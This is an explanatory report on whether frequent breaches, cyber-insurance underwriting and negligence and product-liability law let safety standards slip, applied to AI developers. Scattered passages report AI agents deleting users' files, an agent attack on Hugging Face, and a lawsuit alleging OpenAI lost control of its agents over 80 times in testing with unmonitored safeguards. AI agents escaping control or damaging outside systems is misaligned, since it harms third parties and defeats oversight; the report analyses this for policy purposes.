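These figures exclude customers' losses unless the company compensates them. In RAND's survey, 68 percent of people who had received a breach notice put some cost on the breach, including their inconvenience, and the median among them was $500. If the same were true of a breach affecting 10,000 people, at least 3,400 would each lose $500 or more, for a total of at least $1.7 million. That is over eight times the typical cost to a company that Romanosky found. Respondents estimated their losses from memory, so the true ratio could be much lower, but customers' losses would still matter unless they were a small fraction of this estimate.

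The explanation that customers bear losses from breaches accounts better for why investors' reactions are small than for why they shrank, since customers bore losses in the 1990s too. It also has the clearest practical consequence, because if investors are correctly judging that a breach costs the company little, they will keep reacting weakly until regulators or courts make the company pay more of the cost. Better publicity might revive their interest if they were merely tired of hearing about breaches.

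### What is known about AI incidents?

Nobody seems to have measured whether repeated AI incidents make people tolerate more of them. The Pew Research Center did find that 50 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. This rise suggests that exposure to AI has not simply made people relaxed about it. But Pew did not ask what level of risk people would accept, and people can become more worried about AI while growing used to its everyday errors.

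The closest evidence on behaviour is Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which most of the human testers let a dangerous command through. They had probably stopped paying attention, much as NIST's interviewees grew tired of security warnings. If asked, most of them would presumably have objected to an agent that destroyed their files.

There is no event study of how the Hugging Face incident affected OpenAI's share price, because the company was not yet publicly traded in July 2026. For large listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, an AI failure may affect too little of the business to move the share price much.

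Applying the research on data breaches to AI is an inference, and it is stronger for some harms than for others. The research applies best to leaks of users' chats, which are themselves data breaches, and to products that people cannot easily avoid because an employer or school requires them. In those cases, continued use would again be weak evidence of approval. The research applies less well to injuries from bad medical advice, where the victim can see the harm, and hardly at all to a catastrophe, which people would have no chance to get used to.

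Researchers could test directly whether repeated failures lower people's standards. They could show people a series of realistic AI failures over several months, vary how many each person sees, and then ask everyone to judge the same new failure. They would need to ask separately how worried people are, what they would do, and what precautions the developer should have taken. If people who had seen more failures expected fewer precautions, they would have begun to accept less, whereas a change only in their worry or planned actions would indicate fatigue.

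## Do cyber insurers hold companies to a fixed level of security?

Cyber insurers do not hold companies to a fixed level of security. Until about 2020, they competed for customers partly by asking few questions. Heavy losses from ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, then led them to require specific protections. Prices have since fallen for several years, but insurers do not seem to have relaxed these requirements, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

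Insurers have a stronger reason to be strict about security than customers or investors do. Most customers stay with a company after a breach and most share prices barely move, but an insurer has to pay for part of the damage.

### How a cyber policy works

A company usually applies for cyber insurance through a broker, who earns a percentage of the premium, the price of the policy. An underwriter at the insurer decides whether to offer cover and on what terms. The underwriter may send a questionnaire, scan the company's systems from the internet or question its staff by phone. Many insurers also require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication, where users need a second proof of identity besides a password.

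The deductible is the part of each loss that the company pays itself, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. If an attack costs the company $400,000, the insurer pays $375,000. If it costs $3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the company pays the rest.

Most cyber policies cover both a company's own losses, such as lost business and ransoms, and claims that other people bring against it, as Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) explain in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a Bank for International Settlements report. They commonly exclude war, attacks by states and failures of infrastructure such as electricity grids. Some companies buy a dedicated policy, while others add a little cyber cover to another policy through an endorsement. Endorsements made up 63 percent of US cyber policies in 2025 but only 4 percent of premiums,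 according to Hinton (2026) in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*.

Insurers judge their results mainly by the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. At a loss ratio of 53 percent, an insurer spends $53 of every $100 in premiums on claims and has $47 left for staff, commissions and profit. The ratio does not measure security, because it stays the same if clients' losses double and the insurer doubles its prices. An underwriter can therefore accept a badly protected client at a high enough price, so pricing alone does not limit how much risk an insurer takes on.

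### Insurers as private regulators

In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would insure its network and that discounts would steer them towards safer systems. Woods and Moore tested such predictions in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020), using interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and earlier studies of policies, application forms and claims.

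They found that insurers were most useful after an attack, when they gave clients quick access to lawyers and technical experts. The evidence that insurers prevented attacks was much weaker. 45 percent of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators did not take the client's security into account. Discounts were small compared with the cost of most controls, and contracts rarely obliged a client to keep any control in place. In one exceptional case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because the company had left systems on their factory settings and used software too old to receive security updates, despite stating otherwise in its application. Many in the industry thought the client should have negotiated the terms that allowed this out of the contract.

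Competition explains much of this. Underwriters who asked difficult questions lost business because brokers could take clients to insurers that asked easier ones. Brokers' commissions also gave them little reason to seek a cheaper policy with more security duties. Woods and Moore call the result a race to the bottom in risk assessment. Payment card companies avoided a similar race by writing one security standard together and enforcing it on every merchant. Insurers would probably break competition law if they did the same.

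Insurers also had little data. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* (2023) recounts that AIG, one of the first companies to sell cyber cover, estimated losses from online attacks by comparing them with fires. Its chief operating officer later called the model "a complete guess". Other insurers copied their competitors' prices, and those with the most claims data tend to keep it to themselves. Even a large insurer's results can swing widely. Starr's loss ratio was 96 percent in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), and under 4 percent in 2025. (The NAIC, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, represents US state insurance regulators.)

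Cyber insurers also face the risk that one event will hit many clients at once, whereas a fire insurer does not expect buildings in every city to burn on the same day. Three companies provide over 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a serious outage in 2025. Insurers mostly handle this risk with limits and exclusions, which protect the insurer without making any client safer.

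### What ransomware changed

Ransomware made lax underwriting expensive. In 2020, three of the four largest cyber insurers had unprofitable loss ratios, according to the NAIC. Insurers responded by raising prices, as the table shows. Its figures come from the NAIC's annual reports and cover insurers based in the United States. The last column divides premiums by policies.

| Year | Premiums (billions) | Policies (millions) | Average premium |
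|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 | 4.02 | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.83 | 3.75 | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $7.26 | 3.91 | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $7.25 | 4.37 | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 | 4.37 | $1,620 |
| 2025 | $7.46 | 5.84 | $1,280 |

In 2021 premiums rose by 75 percent while the number of policies fell, so insurers were charging more per policy. The average premium fell in 2025 in large part because of a surge in cheap endorsements, though lower prices also contributed.

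Insurers also became much stricter. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews and a workshop with 96 people, mostly from the insurance and security industries. It found that underwriters demanded multi-factor authentication, secure offline backups, regular software updates, networks divided into separate parts, and software that detects and stops attacks on individual computers. One underwriter said that insurers were trying to force minimum standards up "so that the losses come down".

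A private regulator would hold companies to a fixed level of security, but the insurers wanted to restore their profits, and this sometimes led them to different decisions. Some insurers stopped covering whole sectors, such as local government, education and manufacturing. A broker told Mott and colleagues that placing new clients from these sectors had become almost impossible, even when their security was "best in class". Insurers could therefore refuse a well-protected school while covering a less careful company in a more profitable sector.

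Insurers also struggled to check whether clients had the controls they claimed. One client had backup procedures, as its insurer required, but had not made a backup for 18 months. Another had installed detection software on every computer and truthfully said so on its form, but had never switched it from learning mode to blocking attacks. An incident responder estimated that a reasonable assessment would cost at least £15,000, not much less than most organisations paid for their policy.

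### Did the requirements fall along with prices?

Cyber insurance prices have been falling for years, so insurers' security standards should have slipped by now if competition were enough to lower them. Worldwide, prices had dropped 22 percent from their mid-2022 peak by 2025, according to figures from the broker Howden that the NAIC quotes. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that US prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. S&P Global reports average cuts of 7 percent in the UK, and 19 percent for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion.

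The US loss ratio meanwhile rose from 48.7 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025, its highest level since the ransomware surge. An analyst at the rating agency AM Best told Reinsurance News that insurers raised prices immediately during that surge, but that prices are now falling even faster as the ratio rises.

A higher loss ratio does not prove that insurers have accepted weaker security. If claims had stayed the same, a price cut of about 8 percent would have raised the ratio from 48.7 to 53 percent. Insurers also had room to cut prices, since Howden found that claims and running costs took up about 70 percent of premiums on average between 2022 and 2024. Some of the fall in prices may therefore just reflect competition reducing unusually high profits.

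The little evidence on security controls suggests that insurers still require them. In 2026 the broker IOA wrote that companies can easily get the limits they need if they "demonstrate solid cyber hygiene". Currat and colleagues, who interviewed insurers, brokers and regulators, find that insurers increasingly examine the security of a client's suppliers too, and offer better terms to clients that supervise their suppliers well. But brokers and insurers have an interest in describing the market as disciplined. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings expects that a sharp correction would include a "tightening of underwriting standards", which implies that insurers could be stricter now.

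Insurers may also have kept their existing requirements because they no longer lose many sales by enforcing them. Once most companies have multi-factor authentication, an insurer that demands it turns few customers away. A harder test would be whether insurers insist on a new control that many clients lack and competitors don't require. Researchers could also compare the same insurers' application forms from 2022 and 2026, and the answers that led to a refusal in each year.

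Prices and breadth of cover therefore clearly depend on the market, while the list of required controls seems to depend on it less. But a fixed list of controls does not keep risk below a fixed level. According to figures Hinton takes from the NAIC's 2026 report, the average time attackers needed to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. A company that updates its software as often as it did in 2018 is now at much greater risk.

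Chubb has come closer than other insurers to setting a threshold. It introduced a clause that makes a client bear part of a loss if attackers used a flaw the client had left unrepaired for 46 days, and the client's share grows at 90, 180 and 365 days. These deadlines do not change when other companies become slower at repairing flaws. They are generous, though, if attackers need only hours, and a client can still leave a flaw open if it accepts a larger share of any loss.

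### Do the required controls reduce claims?

Insurers report that better security has reduced claims, but saying so also helps them sell policies and monitoring services. One start-up insurer reported that scanning its clients for weaknesses cut ransomware claims by 65 percent between April and September 2020. The figure, which Woods attributes to the company, comes without a comparison group of similar companies that weren't scanned.

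Currat and colleagues think improved security is the main reason that the number of claims has stabilised or fallen in some parts of the market. Chubb's large clients made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from 15 in 2024. But the average cost of their claims doubled, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Together, these figures suggest that the cost per 100 policies rose from $33 million to $44 million. For smaller companies, the average cost of a claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

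Insurers' choice of clients can also make controls look more effective than they are. Suppose an insurer has 80 well-protected clients, 10 percent of whom make a claim each year, and 20 badly protected ones, 40 percent of whom do. It receives 16 claims a year from 100 clients. If it drops the 20 badly protected clients, the rate falls to 10 claims per 100 clients, although no company has become safer. A convincing study would follow the same companies before and after they adopted a control, and include those that insurers had turned away.

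### What claims data miss

Insurance covers about 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to an estimate cited by Currat and colleagues. Estimates of those losses vary widely, from around $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, but insurers worldwide collected only $15.3 billion in cyber premiums in 2024. According to the NAIC's 2026 report, only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized businesses have cyber cover. Insurers' claims therefore come mostly from companies that could afford a policy and qualify for one.

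Even insured companies have little reason to report losses smaller than their deductible. Some claims also involve no serious incident. According to the NAIC, US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment. Many of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit.

Harm to outsiders appears in the data only if the insured company has to pay for it. A patient whose records are stolen, but who neither sues nor receives compensation, costs the insurer nothing. Claims from outsiders are rising, and they take longer to settle, so losses from recent years may turn out higher than they look now.

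Insurers also learn less from claims than they could. Woods explains that US insurers often put lawyers in charge of investigating an attack so that the findings stay confidential if someone sues. This can keep evidence of careless security out of the records insurers need to work out which controls help.

### A control that nobody buys

Even a well-informed insurer would have too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose a security control costs a company $30,000 a year, and its only benefit to the company is to reduce expected insured losses by $20,000. The control also reduces the losses of outsiders, such as customers whose data would otherwise be stolen, by $40,000.

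| Point of view | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, with no discount | $0 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Company, with a $20,000 discount | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Society as a whole | $60,000 | $30,000 | +$30,000 |

The control would benefit society overall, but the company has no reason to buy it. The insurer saves $20,000 in claims, so it can offer a discount of up to that amount without losing money, but even the full $20,000 would leave the company $10,000 short. The company would need a discount of more than $30,000, which would lose the insurer over $10,000 a year.

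A legal duty could close the gap. If the company had to compensate outsiders for more than a quarter of their losses, the control would save more than $10,000 extra. If the policy covered that compensation, the insurer would make the saving and could pass it on as a larger discount. A fine of more than $10,000 a year for lacking the control would also close the gap, provided the insurer gave the full $20,000 discount.

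The insurer could instead refuse to cover any company without the control. This would work only if the company valued its cover enough to accept the extra cost and could not get similar cover from another insurer that didn't require the control.

Woods and Moore consider the possibility that an insurer also covers some of the outsiders, and so saves money when one client's security protects another. But Chubb, the largest cyber insurer in the United States, has only about 8 percent of the domestic market. Even if every outsider had cyber insurance and Chubb covered 8 percent of their losses, Chubb would save about $3,200, roughly a third of the missing $10,000. None of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned this reason for encouraging security.

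### Insuring AI

Some insurance policies leave it unclear whether they cover losses from AI, a problem insurers already know from cyberattacks. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread through companies around the world, and about 85 percent of the insured losses fell under property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers call this "silent cyber" and have spent years rewriting policies to remove it.

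Currat and colleagues describe growing concern about "silent AI". If an AI system gives a client bad advice or leaks the client's data, the loss might fall under cyber, professional liability or product liability insurance, none of which insurers designed with AI in mind. Insurers may not have charged for the risk, and it can be hard to establish whether the AI, its developer or its user caused the harm.

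One response from insurers is to exclude the risk. Since 2026 they have been able to add generative-AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to others. An exclusion leaves the business without cover for the harm and sets no standard of safety. A business that expects to pay for the harm itself has more reason to be careful. If it cannot pay, or the law does not require it to, the victims bear the cost.

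Cyber insurers have been less wary. Most cyber policies did not exclude AI as of June 2026, and Munich Re, a large reinsurer, considered the AI risks in them manageable without broad exclusions. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, including Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL's endorsement for generative AI. Currat and colleagues do not mention a minimum level of safety that an AI system must reach to qualify for either.

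Predictions of how insurers will treat AI agents are inferred from their record on cyberattacks, and are most plausible for frequent, moderate losses such as leaked data or deleted files. Insurers could learn which safeguards prevent these losses and require them for cover, but they would have to check that the safeguards work. A company could truthfully say on a questionnaire that a person must approve an agent's dangerous commands, even if its staff let most of them through, as the human testers did in Anthropic's test of its coding agent. An insurer would learn more by planting dangerous commands itself. If it covered only companies that blocked at least 95 of every 100, it would be setting an absolute standard for that safeguard.

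Insurance is much less suited to preventing an AI catastrophe. An insurer with a $100 million limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) puts worldwide cyber premiums at just over $16 billion in 2025. That is less than a tenth of the damage from a $200 billion disaster of the kind OpenAI's framework covers.

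## Can common bad practice lower the legal standard of care?

Common bad practice does not excuse a company in an ordinary negligence case, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless. But it can weaken the law indirectly, because jurors tend to treat what most companies do as reasonable, and some product-liability tests depend on how much safety people expect. Courts have barely begun to apply any of these rules to frontier AI developers.

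Unlike insurance, the law could give companies a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. The standard of care is the level of precaution the law requires, and a company that falls below it is negligent. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard, and that this caused their loss. Lawyers call an industry's usual practice its custom.

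### The tugboats without radios

In March 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a reliable radio, so their captains missed the storm warnings. The cargo owners presented evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts, according to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) in H2O's open casebook for law students. According to the study guide Casebriefs, four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm.

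In 1932, Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York rejected the tug owner's defence that tug companies did not customarily supply radios. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges still rely on these lines. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), a page in a database of case law, lists later rulings that quote them, including one on a train derailment in Ohio.

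The facts of the case were less extreme than Hand's wording. Radios were cheap, other tugs already had them, and the trial judge had even found their use almost universal. Hand therefore did not have to condemn an industry for omitting a precaution nobody had tried. Likewise, an AI developer would be easiest to sue if it left out a safeguard that some competitors already used.

### The Hand formula

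Hand later turned this reasoning into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when B is less than P × L. If the precaution would make the accident less likely but not prevent it entirely, P is the reduction in probability.

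Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $4 million loss by 2 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × $4 million, or $80,000, so the law requires it even if no company in the industry takes it. If products become more dangerous and the possible loss grows to $40 million, the standard rises too, and the law requires spending up to $800,000 for the same reduction in risk.

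The formula also counts losses to outsiders, which insurers mostly ignore. In the insurance example, the $30,000 security control prevents $60,000 of harm in total, so a company that went without it would be negligent under the formula.

Competitors' carelessness can still affect the result by making a precaution less useful. If half the attackers whom the $50,000 precaution stops would do the same damage by another route, it cuts the chance of a loss by only 1 percentage point. Its benefit falls to $40,000, which is less than its cost, so the company no longer has to take it. Developers use the same argument for matching a competitor's weaker safeguards, and the Hand formula does not rule it out.

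For a rare catastrophe, the main difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of harm. If a safeguard lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one in 100,000, it would be worth $2 million. An expert who put the reduction at one in 10 million would value it at $20,000. A jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

### Where custom still counts

Custom remains evidence in a negligence case. A company can cite common practice to show that it acted reasonably, and a plaintiff can cite the company's departure from that practice to show that it acted unreasonably. US judges normally tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and do not give them the Hand formula. Jurors may answer that question by considering what most people do.

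Experiments by the legal scholar Christopher Brett Jaeger, reported in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), suggest that people judging whether someone acted reasonably rely more on custom than on whether a precaution is worth its cost, when they have information about both. Widespread carelessness could therefore lower the standard that juries apply even if the legal rule stays the same.

In medical malpractice, custom usually sets the standard itself. A doctor who did what competent colleagues do is generally not negligent, on the theory that judges and jurors lack the expertise to second-guess a profession's judgment. English judges follow a similar rule, but since 1997 they have been able to reject a medical practice that has no logical basis.

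American courts have occasionally refused to accept a profession's custom as the standard of care. Eye doctors once did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held a doctor negligent for following this custom, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The next year, the state legislature passed a law to restore deference to doctors.

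AI developers have a weaker case than doctors for this deference, although they also know far more about their work than a jury does. Doctors share long-established training and a duty to the patient in front of them, whereas safety practices at AI companies are only a few years old, and many of the possible victims are not customers. US courts have mostly refused to create a separate malpractice standard for software developers.

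### Which legal tests can drift?

Someone harmed by a product does not always have to prove negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Most product-liability law is only partly strict, because the injured person still has to show that the product was defective. Courts use different tests for defectiveness, and common bad practice can weaken some of them much more easily than others.

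| Legal test | What the court decides | Effect of common bad practice |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the company took reasonable care | Jurors may treat common practice as reasonable |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whether the activity caused the harm | Little, unless the activity becomes so common that it no longer qualifies |
| Consumer expectations | Whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect | Weaker protection if users come to expect failures |
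| Risk and benefit | Whether a safer design was worth its cost | Harder to prove if nobody has built a safer design |
| "State of the art" defence | Whether anyone could have known of or prevented the danger | Little if the court looks at the best knowledge, much more if it looks at usual practice |

The consumer-expectations test is the most vulnerable to common bad practice because it depends on what users expect. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files. If agents rarely do this, the user will not expect it, and the product is defective under this test. After five years of similar accidents, most users might expect it, and a court that applied the test literally could find the same agent acceptable.

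In California, users' low expectations don't necessarily protect a manufacturer. Since 1978, a plaintiff has been able to prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect or that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A plaintiff can therefore still win when users expected little safety. In 1994 the state's supreme court also restricted the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety ordinary users can reasonably judge. Few people know how safe an AI agent could be, so a court might not apply that test to one.

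Strict liability for dangerous activities can stop applying to an activity once it becomes common. US courts impose it for activities, such as blasting, that remain very risky even with reasonable care and are not in common use. Training a frontier model might qualify, since only a few companies do it. But running AI agents is becoming an everyday business activity, and a court could find it too common to qualify, however dangerous it was.

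### The EU's new rules

The European Union has rewritten its product-liability law to cover software, including AI. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires.

The word "entitled" makes this test harder to weaken than one based on what users actually expect. Under a recital to the directive, courts should assess objectively what the public at large is entitled to expect. If everyone knew that AI agents leaked private data, a court could still decide that the public was entitled to agents that did not. Courts must also consider official safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity, and a product's ability to keep learning after release. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists,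 so a developer does not have to match the safest competitor.

Article 11 of the EU's Product Liability Directive contains a state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an industry's usual practices and safety standards do not determine whether the defence applies. So even if no AI developer knew of a danger, the defence would fail if accessible research had revealed it.

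If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after its release, for example through software updates, the defence depends on the state of knowledge throughout the period of control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would therefore have to keep up with new discoveries. Under certain conditions, EU member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

Prompt injection would be a hard case. Developers could not say the weakness was undiscoverable, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has publicly warned about it. But they could argue that nobody is entitled to expect protection that no one knows how to provide. An English judge rejected a similar argument in 2001, in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew of the risk but at first had no way to screen for it, and the judge held that the public was still entitled to expect clean blood.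 Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a danger was avoidable.

The directive leaves out much of the harm AI might cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July 2026 attack.

### Do lower expectations lower the law?

Legal scholars have long worried about a similar problem in American privacy law. Under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant to intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If people expect only the privacy that courts have given them, judges learn nothing new by consulting those expectations. A government could also reduce people's rights by announcing more surveillance and waiting for them to get used to it.

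In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz tested part of this worry by surveying US adults before and after *Riley v. California*, the unanimous June 2014 Supreme Court ruling that police normally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The ruling was surprising and made national news. The four surveys, each of between 700 and 1,399 people, started two weeks before the ruling and ended two years after it.

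| Question | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected privacy of a phone's contents (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches that people thought needed a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Expected privacy from police switching on a laptop's webcam (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| Expected privacy from facial recognition at a sports event (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

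A week after the ruling, people expected slightly more privacy for their phones, but the change was gone within a year. It occurred only among the 40 percent who said they had heard of the ruling, and expectations about physical searches did not change significantly. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that expectations are much more stable than judges had assumed.

This offers some reassurance that a few lenient rulings would not lower what the public expects of AI companies. But *Riley* expanded people's rights, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that a ruling in favour of the police would have been a stronger test, because it would have contradicted what most people already believed the law to be.

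The last two rows of the table are less comforting. Expected privacy from webcam searches fell by 0.28 points in two years, more than the 0.21-point rise that followed *Riley*. Expectations about facial recognition and police access to emails also fell, while those about several other searches did not change. *Riley* does not explain these declines, because they appeared only in the later surveys and went in the opposite direction. Expectations can therefore fall without a court ruling, perhaps through experience or news, and ambient insecurity would lower them in the same way.

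*The Real Problem with Katz Circularity* (Donelson, 2021) argues that the real danger is courts withholding protection because people's expectations have been improperly reduced, whatever reduced them. Donelson proposes that courts stop considering whether the person who was searched actually expected privacy. The Supreme Court suggested something similar in 1979, when it wrote that if the government announced on television that it would search every home without a warrant, courts would have to decide what privacy people ought to have. The EU's "entitled to expect" test similarly lets judges in product cases decide what safety people ought to have.

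All this evidence concerns privacy from the police, so applying it to the safety of AI products is an inference.

### What counts as reasonable data security?

Courts and regulators have spent two decades deciding how much security a company owes the people whose data it holds. In the United States, they usually require "reasonable security". Few data breach lawsuits reach trial, so courts rarely say exactly what that means.

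The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose poor security is an unfair business practice. It has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This test is close to the Hand formula. Repeated failures count against the company. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. In 2015, a federal appeals court reasoned that Wyndham should have realised after the second attack that its security might be unlawful.

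An order that sets a vague standard is hard to enforce, as *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows. An employee at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the records of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not prohibit any specific act, and a judge could not have determined whether LabMD was obeying it.

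The court's ruling pushed the FTC towards orders that list specific duties, such as encryption, staff training and limits on who can see the data. Such orders are easier to enforce, though a fixed list can fall behind new methods of attack. The court did not decide that companies may have poor security, and its ruling does not prevent negligence suits.

Some states instead refer to standards that outside experts publish. In 2016 California's attorney general wrote that a company lacks reasonable security if it omits any applicable item on a published list of 20 security controls. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against negligence claims over a data breach if their written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. When a framework is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version.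 A similar Connecticut law from 2021 protects companies only from punitive damages, which courts award to punish wrongdoing.

A safe harbour of this kind prevents common bad practice from lowering the standard, because the framework does not change when companies become careless. But the safe harbour only requires a company to have a suitable programme, and does not limit how often the company may lose people's data. Copying it for AI would be risky if the "recognised framework" were the developer's own safety framework, since each developer would then write the rules that protect it from lawsuits.

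### California's and New York's AI laws

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a level of safety that a frontier model must reach. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

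The developer chooses the standard, and the state can penalise it for not keeping to it. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a framework contained a competitor clause, a developer that met the clause's conditions could lower its safeguards and still comply with SB 53. (The framework that OpenAI wrote for this law has no such clause.)

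This makes the wording of a framework legally important. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). A clear promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, so the law may give developers a reason to promise less or write less precisely.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with changes that removed this ban and brought it close to SB 53. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers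 to take reasonable care against critical harms.

Ordinary negligence law still applies to developers in both states. The vetoed and deleted provisions would have let the state enforce reasonable care before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit normally requires an injury.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. The suit does not rely on SB 53 or on negligence.

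The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

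OpenAI's reply resembles the tug owner's defence. A spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this would not be enough in a negligence case, because a whole industry can be careless. The fact that other labs face the same challenge could still help OpenAI if it showed that nobody knows how to prevent such incidents. But OpenAI was not running monitors that, by its own estimate, would have raised the alarm before the breach. A court weighing costs and benefits would ask what it would have cost to switch them on.

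The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on how its conduct compares with its own promises, so a developer that had promised less would have been less exposed to it. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, because California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

Courts have applied nuisance law to industry-wide practices before. California courts held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing its dangers, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Other states' courts have been more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to a company that sold opioids, partly because it did not want judges to take over the regulation of products, an objection OpenAI could also raise.

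The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be only $400,000, but it could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is asking for court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger. The *LabMD* ruling does not bind California's courts, but it gives regulators good reason to make such orders specific.

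No court seems to have ruled on the claims yet. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter about a week after filing, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

A lawsuit that Florida filed in June 2026 could test the standard of care more directly. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The lawsuit concerns ChatGPT rather than the July attack.

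### Weakening a safeguard after recognising a risk

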